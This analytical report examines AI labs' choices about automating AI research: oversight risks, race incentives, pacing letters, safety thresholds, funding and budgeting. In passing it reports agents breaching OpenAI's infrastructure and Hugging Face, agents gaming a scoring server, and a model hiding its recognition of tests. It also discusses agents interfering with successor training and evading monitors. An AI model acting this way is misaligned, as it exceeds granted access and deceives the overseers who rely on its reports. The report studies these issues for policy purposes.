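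Human-led research can fail too. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools, a gap that resulted from human decisions. Agents can also catch human mistakes. Anthropic found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. But thousands of copies of one model may share a flaw, and a reviewer based on the same model could miss it.

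Lermen supports the fourth premise by arguing that a program can score a faster kernel or a correct proof, while nobody has a good score for honesty or for willingness to accept correction. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. But agents can do safety research too, and a lab can compensate for the imbalance by giving safety a larger share of its effort. If a lab puts 10% of its research effort into safety, and agents then make capability research twice as productive and safety research 1.5 times as productive, raising the safety share to about 13% restores the old ratio of safety results to capability results. If agents did not speed up safety research, the share would have to rise to about 18%. A lab could make either increase, but this remedy assumes that more effort can answer the open questions in safety, some of which concern what a safe system would be.

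The loss of oversight is the strongest of the four premises because it doesn't depend on progress accelerating. How serious it is depends on the task. When an agent rewrites a kernel, a test can show whether the new version gives the same answers. An agent that chooses training data or designs the tests for the next model can affect that model's behaviour in ways much harder to notice. Anthropic's policy treats this as a separate danger, since AI systems used throughout a lab could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety. A lab that automates easily checked tasks first can therefore get part of the benefit with less added risk.

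### Private and public returns

A lab's private return on automation is what the lab gains after subtracting the cost. The public return also includes gains and losses to everyone else. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on automation and earns an extra $10 billion, of which $6 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have paid its rivals. The lab is $7 billion better off.

Its rivals lose the $6 billion, while customers gain, say, $3 billion from better products. Suppose automation also adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion. The public return in billions of dollars is then

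$$7 - 6 + 3 - 5 = -1$$

The lab would go ahead even though the world as a whole would be worse off. If customers gained $10 billion instead of $3 billion, the public return would be $6 billion, and automation would leave the world better off overall. Published discoveries and medical advances could push the public return above the private one. Nobody knows the size of the accident risk, which matters most in this calculation.

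Both automating AI development and improving models directly can be worth more to a lab than to society, because the lab takes customers from rivals and leaves outsiders with part of the risk. Automation widens this gap if its added risks fall mainly on people outside the lab. Making labs pay for the harm they cause would narrow the gap but not close it, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

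### A race between two labs

Competition can make labs take risks that they would rather avoid even for their own sake. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a year if neither automates its research. Automating costs a lab $1 billion a year and takes $5 billion from the other lab, unless that lab automates too. Each lab that automates also raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, at an expected cost of $2 billion to each of them. This table gives one lab's yearly profit in billions of dollars:

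| | The other lab stays slow | The other lab automates |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab stays slow** | 10 | 3 |
| **This lab automates** | 12 | 5 |

Each lab earns $2 billion more by automating, whatever the other does. So both automate and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion at the slower pace. The table leaves out any harm to the public, which would further favor the slower pace.

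The result depends on how much a lead is worth. A lab automates because it takes $5 billion from its rival by doing so, which is more than the $3 billion that automation costs it, including its share of the accident risk. If rivals could copy most of the improvements and a lead was worth only $2 billion, neither lab would automate, even without an agreement.

With a lead worth $5 billion, the labs could agree not to automate, but each would be tempted to cheat. A lab that automates in secret gains $2 billion a year until its rival notices. If the rival then automates too, the lab that cheated earns $5 billion a year less than it would have under the agreement. Over two years, cheating is profitable only if it stays secret for more than about 17 months. Good inspections could therefore sustain an agreement, provided the honest lab can catch up after it discovers the cheating, which may not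 be possible if a lead compounds. Anthropic considers the incentive to cheat enormous for this reason, and adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

### What the labs have asked for

In July 2026, employees of several competing labs signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that describes much the same problem. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduced it. The signatories argue that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including technology and rules. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out that they did not ask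 for a pause.

The letter's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also helped shape the letter's wording.

This roughly matches the two-lab example, which implies that companies that prefer a slower pace but lose by slowing alone would ask for someone to coordinate them. Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals do is also consistent with the example, since the company says a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab is ahead.

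But signing a letter is easy, and this one doesn't bind any company. A lab could also support a slowdown to preserve its lead, or because it expects that no agreement will happen. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers include about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz also notes that SpaceX's AI division is conspicuously absent. One large lab that stayed out could undo an agreement among the others, and so could developers in China, whose published models Axios describes as closing the gap.

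Critics disagree about whether the letter asks for too much or too little. Fist and colleagues object that it gives no specific evidence for its claims and that "pacing" could mean almost any policy. They also warn that slowing AI could delay economic growth and scientific discoveries. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could cost money for many people who have nothing to do with the labs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause extinction, thinks the letter badly understates the danger.

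Others want the labs to act without waiting for an international effort. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate their own pace. Coordination may be legally difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and one OpenAI signatory named antitrust law as an obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that no lab has solved the safety problems well enough to continue responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

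### OpenAI's restrictions in summer 2026

By then, OpenAI had slowed some of its work without any agreement. On July 20, it discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. They had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The company used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to monitor more of its training. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's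 safety framework, so the company moved work on Astra to more secure environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and within days began to release the model with stronger safeguards.

The two-lab example can explain why a lab might slow down alone. If a lab's own expected loss from automating rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, it does better to stay slow whatever its rival does. The July incident plausibly had this kind of effect by making it much riskier for OpenAI itself to continue as before. A lab has less reason to stop when the danger is mainly to other people.

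The new safeguards also made research more expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If agents cost 20% more to run, a lab that allocates its budget according to marginal returns should use fewer of them. Proper monitoring therefore changes how the lab divides its research effort, as well as the level of risk.

The August restrictions show what can happen when a lab limits one use of its chips. In the first week, OpenAI gave other models 17.2% more chips for reinforcement learning, which made up for about 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models. If $A$ is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and $B$ the allocation to all the others, then

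$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A$$

so $B$ was about 2.9 times $A$. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in the work that OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The July shutdown hit a service that many teams shared, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while they adapted. By contrast, when only a single model was restricted, researchers could use the chips for other work. OpenAI makes the same distinction and suggests that debates about the pace of AI should consider where restricted computing power will go.

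Moving chips to other models can still reduce risk. If training those models was half as risky per chip as training Astra, the August restrictions reduced risk by about 57% as much as leaving the chips idle would have. If it was a tenth as risky, the figure is about 91%. OpenAI has not published anything that would show which is closer. The data cover only one week and one kind of training. Some of the lost work may also have been useful for safety, since most of the Astra-class experiments in the preceding weeks had been tests of safety and security measures.

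A limit on automated research could have a similar result. A lab that had to run fewer agents could use the chips for larger training runs, and its models might improve almost as fast as before. But people would be doing more of the research, so the limit could still improve oversight.

### Thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that does AI research. OpenAI's are in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which it plans to revise.

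| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | Pursue public goals for security, monitoring and alignment, and publish a risk report that outsiders review |
| OpenAI (High) | Models help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
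| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Reduce the risk during development as well |

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress. If a lab's training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined effect is equivalent to 9 times the compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 81. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean twice the output per researcher, which would be a much lower bar.

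A threshold based on the pace of progress may be detected too late. If a lab needs six months of data to confirm that progress has doubled, it will already have made a year's worth of normal progress. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, a lab that took three months to confirm the change would have made 15 months of normal progress. The thresholds based on what models can do could give an earlier warning, but they are harder to judge. For example, outsiders have no obvious way to tell how far OpenAI's automated research intern is from a very good mid-career engineer.

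The companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a risk threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for using outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks in GPT-5.5 but none for self-improvement, and for never defining in its framework the safeguards that a critical model would need. The July incident led to a similar dispute about OpenAI's cyber threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the incident did not count as critical. Fist and colleagues note that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

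Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not oblige the company to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that at this threshold Anthropic promises to pursue the goals in its public safety roadmap, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) criticises the company for dropping an earlier commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Anthropic replies that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be true for any one lab, but both labs in the two-lab example could reason this way and end up worse off.

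Thresholds can still change what a lab does. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's critical level for cyber capabilities. Cyber capabilities are easier to test than self-improvement, however, because evaluators can see whether a model finds and exploits software flaws.

OpenAI has since proposed that labs share their thresholds. *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as confidence in safety improves. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be or what evidence a lab would need to pass it. A limit on capability would cover both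 direct work and automation, but it would do little to help if a lab lost track of its agents' research while its models were still below the limit.

### Moving resources after a threshold

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, propose a form of pacing that keeps chips and people busy. The first step is to identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a lab crosses one, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of that research. The lab could use those resources to serve customers, develop new applications, make models safer, or better prepare society for them. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

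The proposal accounts for what happened with Astra by specifying where the chips should go. It should also cost labs less than a pause would. In the two-lab example, a lab gives up $2 billion a year by staying slow. If it can earn $1.2 billion from customers with the chips it no longer needs for automated research, an incentive worth a little over $0.8 billion would be enough to keep it slow.

Deciding what counts as automated research would be difficult. The same coding agent can improve both a customer's product and a training method, and a lab with money at stake could describe its work in whichever way suited it. Safety research can also produce tools that make models more capable. If a lab moves its chips to serving customers, it earns more money, which it can later spend on chips for research, so the proposal might delay automation without reducing it much in the long run.

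Fist and colleagues leave several of the hardest questions open, including how to choose the thresholds and how long policymakers would have to act if progress were exponential. They acknowledge that the US government does not yet have the institutions to run such a scheme. They also want any policy to avoid disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries, but one government's incentives can't ensure that. If foreign labs kept automating, American labs would need larger incentives to hold back, and the public would get less safety for the money.

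## What outside funders can change

Labs mostly decide themselves how to split their effort between research automation and direct capability work. Investors, governments and philanthropies can still influence the split by backing new companies, funding research that labs neglect, or paying someone to check what labs are doing. Their effect depends on what would have happened without their money.

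### Additionality

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without a given funder's money. Suppose a foundation can make one grant of $5 million. It could pay for a general research agent that will be worth $1 million a month to researchers for two years, until better models replace it. Or it could pay for tests that detect deception by AI models. No lab will fund these tests, which would be worth only $300,000 a month over the same two years.

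The agent produces $24 million of value, and the tests produce $7.2 million. But if labs would have built an equally good agent three months later, the grant only gives researchers the agent three months early. That is worth $3 million, which is less than the grant cost. All of the $7.2 million from the tests is additional.

In practice, the foundation can't be sure what labs will do. If a result is worth $v$ a month for $L$ months, and there is a probability $p$ that someone else would produce it after a delay of $D$ months, then

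$$\text{expected additional value} = v\,[\,pD + (1-p)L\,]$$

If there is an 80% chance that labs would build the agent anyway, the expected additional value of funding it is also $7.2 million. The foundation should choose the tests only if it is more than 80% sure that labs would build the agent.

The grant for the agent also saves labs the cost of building it. If they spend the savings on a larger training run, the foundation has in effect helped pay for that run. If gains from automation compound, having the agent three months early could be worth more than $3 million, though a foundation worried about faster progress may not want that result.

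How much a grant adds also depends on what other funders do. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pay for research on verifying how AI developers use their chips, but say the NSF should not spend its limited money on this if philanthropists are going to fund it.

### What each kind of funder pays for

Investors want their shares to rise in value, which can happen even if the company would have raised the same money without them. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to automate AI research, had raised $1.2 billion by December 2, 2026. The round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than the company accepted. If one investor had stayed out, another would probably have taken its place. Each investor therefore made little difference individually, even though together they made the company possible.

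According to an incomplete count in Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), investors put more than $3 billion into companies working on self-improving AI in the six months to mid-October. None of the companies had a complete, working self-improvement loop by then. In December, Dean reported that Discovery Loop's agents had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" and that its 43 staff were at least 10 times as productive as people the team had seen elsewhere. Dean did not say how the company measured this.

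Much of this money goes to computing power. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reports that Recursive Superintelligence committed $410 million of the $650 million it had raised to a single contract for Amazon's computing power. As long as chips are scarce, some of that computing power would otherwise have gone to other AI developers, so the investment partly moves research from one company to another.

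Investors can also move researchers from AI labs to startups. Two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil, which raised $200 million in June at a $1 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). In November, Mirendil (2026) announced that it had raised another $1 billion. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of a new $5 billion valuation, and adds that one founder had led an effort at Anthropic to automate AI research. Some of the work that investors funded might therefore have happened at Anthropic anyway.

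The investment may have a larger effect on who can use the results. Mirendil is testing its research agents with outside users. It says one researcher, working with agents, trained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute. If other small teams can do the same, many more organisations could work on improving models directly.

Governments want benefits that companies cannot fully collect, such as scientific knowledge and national security. Some also invest to build up an industry, and Huxiu reports that a Shanghai state fund has backed several Chinese start-ups in self-improving AI. In the United States, a law signed in July 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million for an "American science cloud" intended to give scientists access to AI computing, according to Almeida (2026). An NSF pilot programme has provided researchers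 with chips and data for AI experiments since 2024, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). The NSF has also set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, organisations that will work on technical problems university and company labs cannot easily solve. These programmes support research in general, so their effect on automation depends on how many scientists use them to run agents.

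Philanthropies get no shares for their money, so they have the strongest reason to care whether the work would have happened without them. They are also too small to compete with a company that raises $1.2 billion to build research agents. Work that nobody can sell is a better use of their money. Automated safety research is one candidate, but it may depend less on philanthropy, since Anthropic itself ran the two large experiments described below.

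### Anthropic's experiments with automated safety research

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. It did the work partly through its fellowship programme. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked a group of agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgement (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

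The researchers used two small models that anyone can download. In the main test, the weak model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and the strong model had to learn from those judgements. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct training labels} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

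Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents and their experiments cost about $18,000. The researchers' labour would have cost a similar amount, about $17,000, if they worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for NanoGPT.

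This comparison probably makes the agents look better than they are. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited solutions to the scoring server. Some agents found the correct answers to the questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the company detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests.

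The agents also benefited from human direction. The researchers gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. With these starting points, the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the two researchers. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered nearly three times as much.

The agents' best method worked on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, so the method that recovered 97% may never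 have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the model's own judgements was too simple, but also warn that agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they started with.

A later experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence that such methods can transfer. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in other models. They closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public tests. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

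The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the methods that six safety researchers proposed closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, so the agents' advantage may come mostly from repeated testing. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training. It acknowledges that some kinds of misbehaviour are too rare or too new for any test to measure.

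### Whether funders should pay for safety automation

These results are a good argument for using agents in safety research, but a weaker one for a foundation to fund building them. Anthropic funded the work itself and has published the software that runs its agents. The next general model will also probably do the job better than the agents a grant could fund today.

A foundation could afford to run the agents. $1 million would buy about 55 runs on the scale of the April experiment, at $18,000 each. But repeated runs on one problem soon yield little, so the foundation would need dozens of different problems, each with a score that agents could not easily game. Anthropic suggests that checking results could become a bigger bottleneck in alignment research than coming up with ideas.

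A foundation could pay people to write new problems and keep some of the tests secret from both labs and agents. It could also pay independent researchers to run the agents on models from developers that do little safety work. Labs are likely to spend too little on both, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

### Which research will be automated first

If automation speeds up capability research years before safety research, dangerous models could arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Lermen expects capability research to speed up first because its results are easier to score. Agents can practise against tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026.

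Lermen adds that a model can fake good behaviour during a test but not a correct answer. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model during testing, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised the test, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Anthropic partly agrees with Lermen about scoring. It chose the April problem for being unusually easy to automate, and it describes many problems in alignment as "fuzzier" than those in capability research.

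One reply is that each field contains both kinds of problem. The following table gives rough judgements about five examples:

| Research task | How easily a program can score it | Chip time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing faster kernels | Very easily | Minutes |
| Improving pretraining | Fairly easily, but small tests can mislead | Up to weeks on many chips |
| Reducing known misbehaviour | Fairly easily, but the model may recognise the test | Hours |
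| Finding unknown misbehaviour | With difficulty | Hours to days |
| Deciding what a safe system would be | Not at all | None |

Automation would then reach work on kernels first and work on known misbehaviour soon afterwards, possibly before it transforms pretraining. Each training run in the April experiment took less than two hours, so an agent can test many ideas quickly. An agent working on pretraining may have to wait for a large share of a lab's chips.

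Another reply is that capability may become slower to measure as models improve. If a model can work for a week without help, the obvious test of whether its successor is better also takes a week. Researchers who only want to make a model cheaper avoid this problem, because they can keep its abilities fixed and measure the cost. Many safety tests can also stay short. However, no short test can settle one of the most important safety questions, which is how a model would behave if it had enough power to resist correction.

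Safety research can also make more use of mediocre work. A thousand clumsy attempts to sneak harmful code past a monitor are useful for training the monitor, while testing as many mediocre pretraining ideas would mostly waste compute.

The replies make it doubtful that all capability research will come first. But labs have stronger commercial reasons to automate capability research than safety research, and the safety questions that are hardest to score may matter most for a very capable system. Funders can change the order somewhat by turning more safety problems into ones that agents can work on. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods will help by training agents to judge fuzzy work such as research plans. But agents may learn to satisfy the judge without doing better research.

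### When safety tools speed up capability research

Tools for safety research can also help make models more capable. A better way to train a strong model on unreliable labels could help people supervise advanced AI, but it could also improve a model's skills wherever correct labels are scarce. The software that coordinates the agents is even easier to reuse, because a lab could switch the same agents to capability research by replacing the safety score with a measure of training speed.

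This spillover can be large even when the tool is much better suited to safety research. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capability researchers, and a new tool makes the first group 30% more productive and the second only 2%. The tool adds the equivalent of 300 safety researchers and 400 capability researchers. Safety research still grows faster in percentage terms, but the grant helps only if that matters more than dangerous capabilities arriving earlier.

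Additionality applies to spillover too, so only work that would not have happened without the grant counts. The grant adds only 1,200 researcher-months of capability work if labs would have built an equivalent tool for that work within three months, but it adds 7,200 researcher-months of safety work if safety researchers would have waited two years for theirs. If the labs already have something better, there is no spillover.

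A funder can limit spillover by paying for safety-specific parts, such as tests for deception or models deliberately trained to misbehave. It could also restrict who gets the tool, but then fewer safety researchers would benefit. Anthropic instead released its agent software publicly, so outside researchers can use it on their own models and anyone can adapt it.

Capability research also helps safety research. Both of Anthropic's experiments relied on general Claude models, and safety researchers will continue to benefit from better models even if no foundation funds them. This is another reason for a safety funder not to pay for a general research agent.

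### Measurement, verification and public data

Grants for tools compete with grants that help outsiders to understand and check what labs are doing. This table compares them, again using rough judgements:

| Grant for | Would labs pay anyway? | Spillover to capability research | What could make it worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research agents | Very likely | High | The next general model does the same work |
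| Safety research agents | Partly | Moderate to high | Agents raise scores without improving safety |
| Outside measurement | Partly | Low | Labs withhold the data |
| Verification technology | Rarely | Low | Nobody makes an agreement to verify |
| Public research data | Rarely | Moderate | The data go out of date |

The most detailed proposal for public measurement concerns the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced American and foreign models. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Its current budget is about $15 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the institute's $26 million estimate for a minimal version. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative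 Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs nearly $100 million a year.

About $25 million of the $84 million would pay for developing tests and standards, and $14 million for running tests and following developments in AI. Another $14 million would pay for bringing in experts, sharing results and working with industry and other countries. The remaining $32 million or so would cover support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads. Only part of the total would help people understand automated AI research, because CAISI must also study biological weapons, cyberattacks and foreign models.

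The proposal is cheap compared with what investors are spending on automation. Recursive's $410 million computing contract would pay for a fully funded CAISI for almost five years. The government could then check whether labs have crossed their own thresholds for automated research, which the labs now judge for themselves. But CAISI would need access as well as money, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that little of the best evidence would become public. Fist and colleagues suggest placing CAISI staff inside the labs, which would help the government more than the public.

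Verification technology would let labs or countries check that others are keeping an agreement on chip use. One method is to measure a data centre's power use, which differs between training a model and running one. Another is to repeat a small sample of the computations and compare the results. Few companies have a reason to pay for this before an agreement exists, and Fist and colleagues report that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on it worldwide. The Institute for Progress assumes that a technical expert at CAISI costs $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, doubling the field would cost $17.5 million a year.

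Researchers in this field also need expensive hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. Fist and colleagues propose that chip owners lend equipment and that philanthropies offer prizes. With a prize, funders pay only for a solution. They cite an industry-funded competition that paid more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times. Prizes suit problems with a clear target, but a team that cannot afford a server may be unable to enter. The technology might also fail against someone determined to cheat, who could try to disguise a training run as ordinary use.

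Public data can help safety researchers and people who study the labs. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents recorded every failed idea, whereas researchers usually publish only what worked. A foundation could pay for public collections of these records so that others don't repeat the failures. Developers could also use the records to train better research agents, including ones that work on capabilities.

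Data on how labs divide their chips and staff would carry less of this risk. Fist and colleagues want labs to publish how much compute they use for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people, but oppose a law requiring it. A foundation cannot make a lab disclose these figures, but it can pay analysts to estimate them from public documents, as Denain and Wu did when MiniMax and Z.ai went public.

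## Methods for choosing and revising the split

A lab has to set its budget before anyone knows how much automation will help or whether the gains will compound. It can still choose sensibly if it lists the main possibilities, gives each a probability, and works out which uncertainties are worth spending money to resolve.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab expects 100 units of progress over the next two years from direct capability work alone. It is considering moving 30% of its research effort into automation and sees three possible results. All the numbers are invented.

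| Result of moving 30% to automation | Probability | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| The tools save little time, or the next general model replaces them | 50% | 85 |
| The tools bring a steady gain | 35% | 110 |
| The gains compound | 15% | 180 |

The average is

$$0.5 \times 85 + 0.35 \times 110 + 0.15 \times 180 = 108$$

so automation is better by 8 units on average, even though it is as likely as not to leave the lab 15 units worse off. A lab that would lose its investors if it made less than 90 units of progress might reasonably turn the offer down.

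The choice depends mostly on the chance of the best result:

| Chance of 85 | Chance of 110 | Chance of 180 | Average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 108 | Automation |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 103 | Automation |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 101 | Automation, barely |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 98.5 | Direct work |

Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst result to the best adds 0.95 units to the average, while moving it from the worst to the middle result adds only 0.25. If the other two results keep their relative odds, automation breaks even when the best result has a probability of about 5.6%. Two managers could agree about how well the tools ordinarily work and still want opposite budgets if one puts the chance of compounding at 4% and the other at 15%.

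### What it is worth to know more

If the lab could learn the result in advance, it would automate only when automation was going to win. Its average would be

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.35 \times 110 + 0.15 \times 180 = 115.5$$

A pilot project that always gave the right answer would therefore be worth up to 7.5 units. All of that value comes from avoiding the worst result, a loss of 15 units that would otherwise happen half the time.

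Real pilots sometimes give the wrong result. If a pilot is right 80% of the time about whether automation will beat direct work, it is worth only 2.9 units. If it is right less than about 67% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the average for automation would still be above 100 after a discouraging result and the lab would go ahead with automation whatever the pilot found.

Tadepalli estimated which unknowns matter most for whether AI progress will keep accelerating by itself, which it did in 49% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove an average of 45% of the uncertainty about this, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. Uncertainty here means the variance of a yes-or-no result, $p(1-p)$, which knowing the efficiency rate would reduce from about 0.25 to about 0.14 on average. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of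 the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

That is a good reason to measure efficiency, but a share of uncertainty is not a sum of money. The invented lab could pay to answer either of two questions:

| Question | Share of the variance in automation's result that the answer removes | Value to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Will the gains compound? | 88% | 4.0 units |
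| Will automation beat direct work at all? | 51% | 7.5 units |

Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Knowing whether the gains will compound removes more of the variance because 180 is so far from the other results. But if they won't compound, the lab goes back to direct work and misses the cases where automation would have brought a steady gain.

The efficiency rate helps determine whether gains compound, so knowing it is worth at most 4 units to this lab. A real lab may be able to measure it with little effort, using its own records of how much inference compute successive models need to reach the same score on its research tests. Outsiders have to infer it from prices. The main estimate Tadepalli uses, from the prices of openly available models, is 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,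 judge measurements of this kind fairly feasible but warn that they do not show the cause of an efficiency gain, which could be better algorithms, better data or more training compute.

### Asking managers

The easiest way to improve the estimates is to ask research managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A lab choosing a split should also ask about doubling the agent budget.

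Suppose a manager estimates that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 1.2, doubling compute would multiply it by 1.5, and doubling both would multiply it by 2. If doubling either input costs the same, the next dollar should go to compute. The estimate for doubling both is higher than $1.2 \times 1.5 = 1.8$, which suggests that each input is more useful when the team has more of the other.

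Managers' estimates of how much extra researchers would speed up progress have to be very accurate to show how serious a bottleneck compute is. If researchers and compute have equal weight, and doubling both doubles progress, then doubling researchers alone raises progress by 33% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a serious bottleneck. It raises progress by 47% when the elasticity is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, which implies no bottleneck. Few managers could tell 33% from 47% by intuition. Ten times as many researchers would multiply progress by 1.8 or 4.6, a much easier difference to judge, but no manager has seen a team grow tenfold with the same chips.

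Managers also know that their answers may affect their budgets. Their staff have less reason to exaggerate, but METR's early trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, and that a survey with fixed categories can miss new work such as reading agents' logs.

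Even when staff report their productivity gains accurately, it is hard to estimate how much those gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain if the roughly fourfold gain its staff reported was right. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would be enough, which is only slightly more than the reported gain.

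### Randomising agents and compute

A lab can avoid much of this guesswork by giving randomly chosen teams more agents or chips and comparing what they produce with what the other teams produce.

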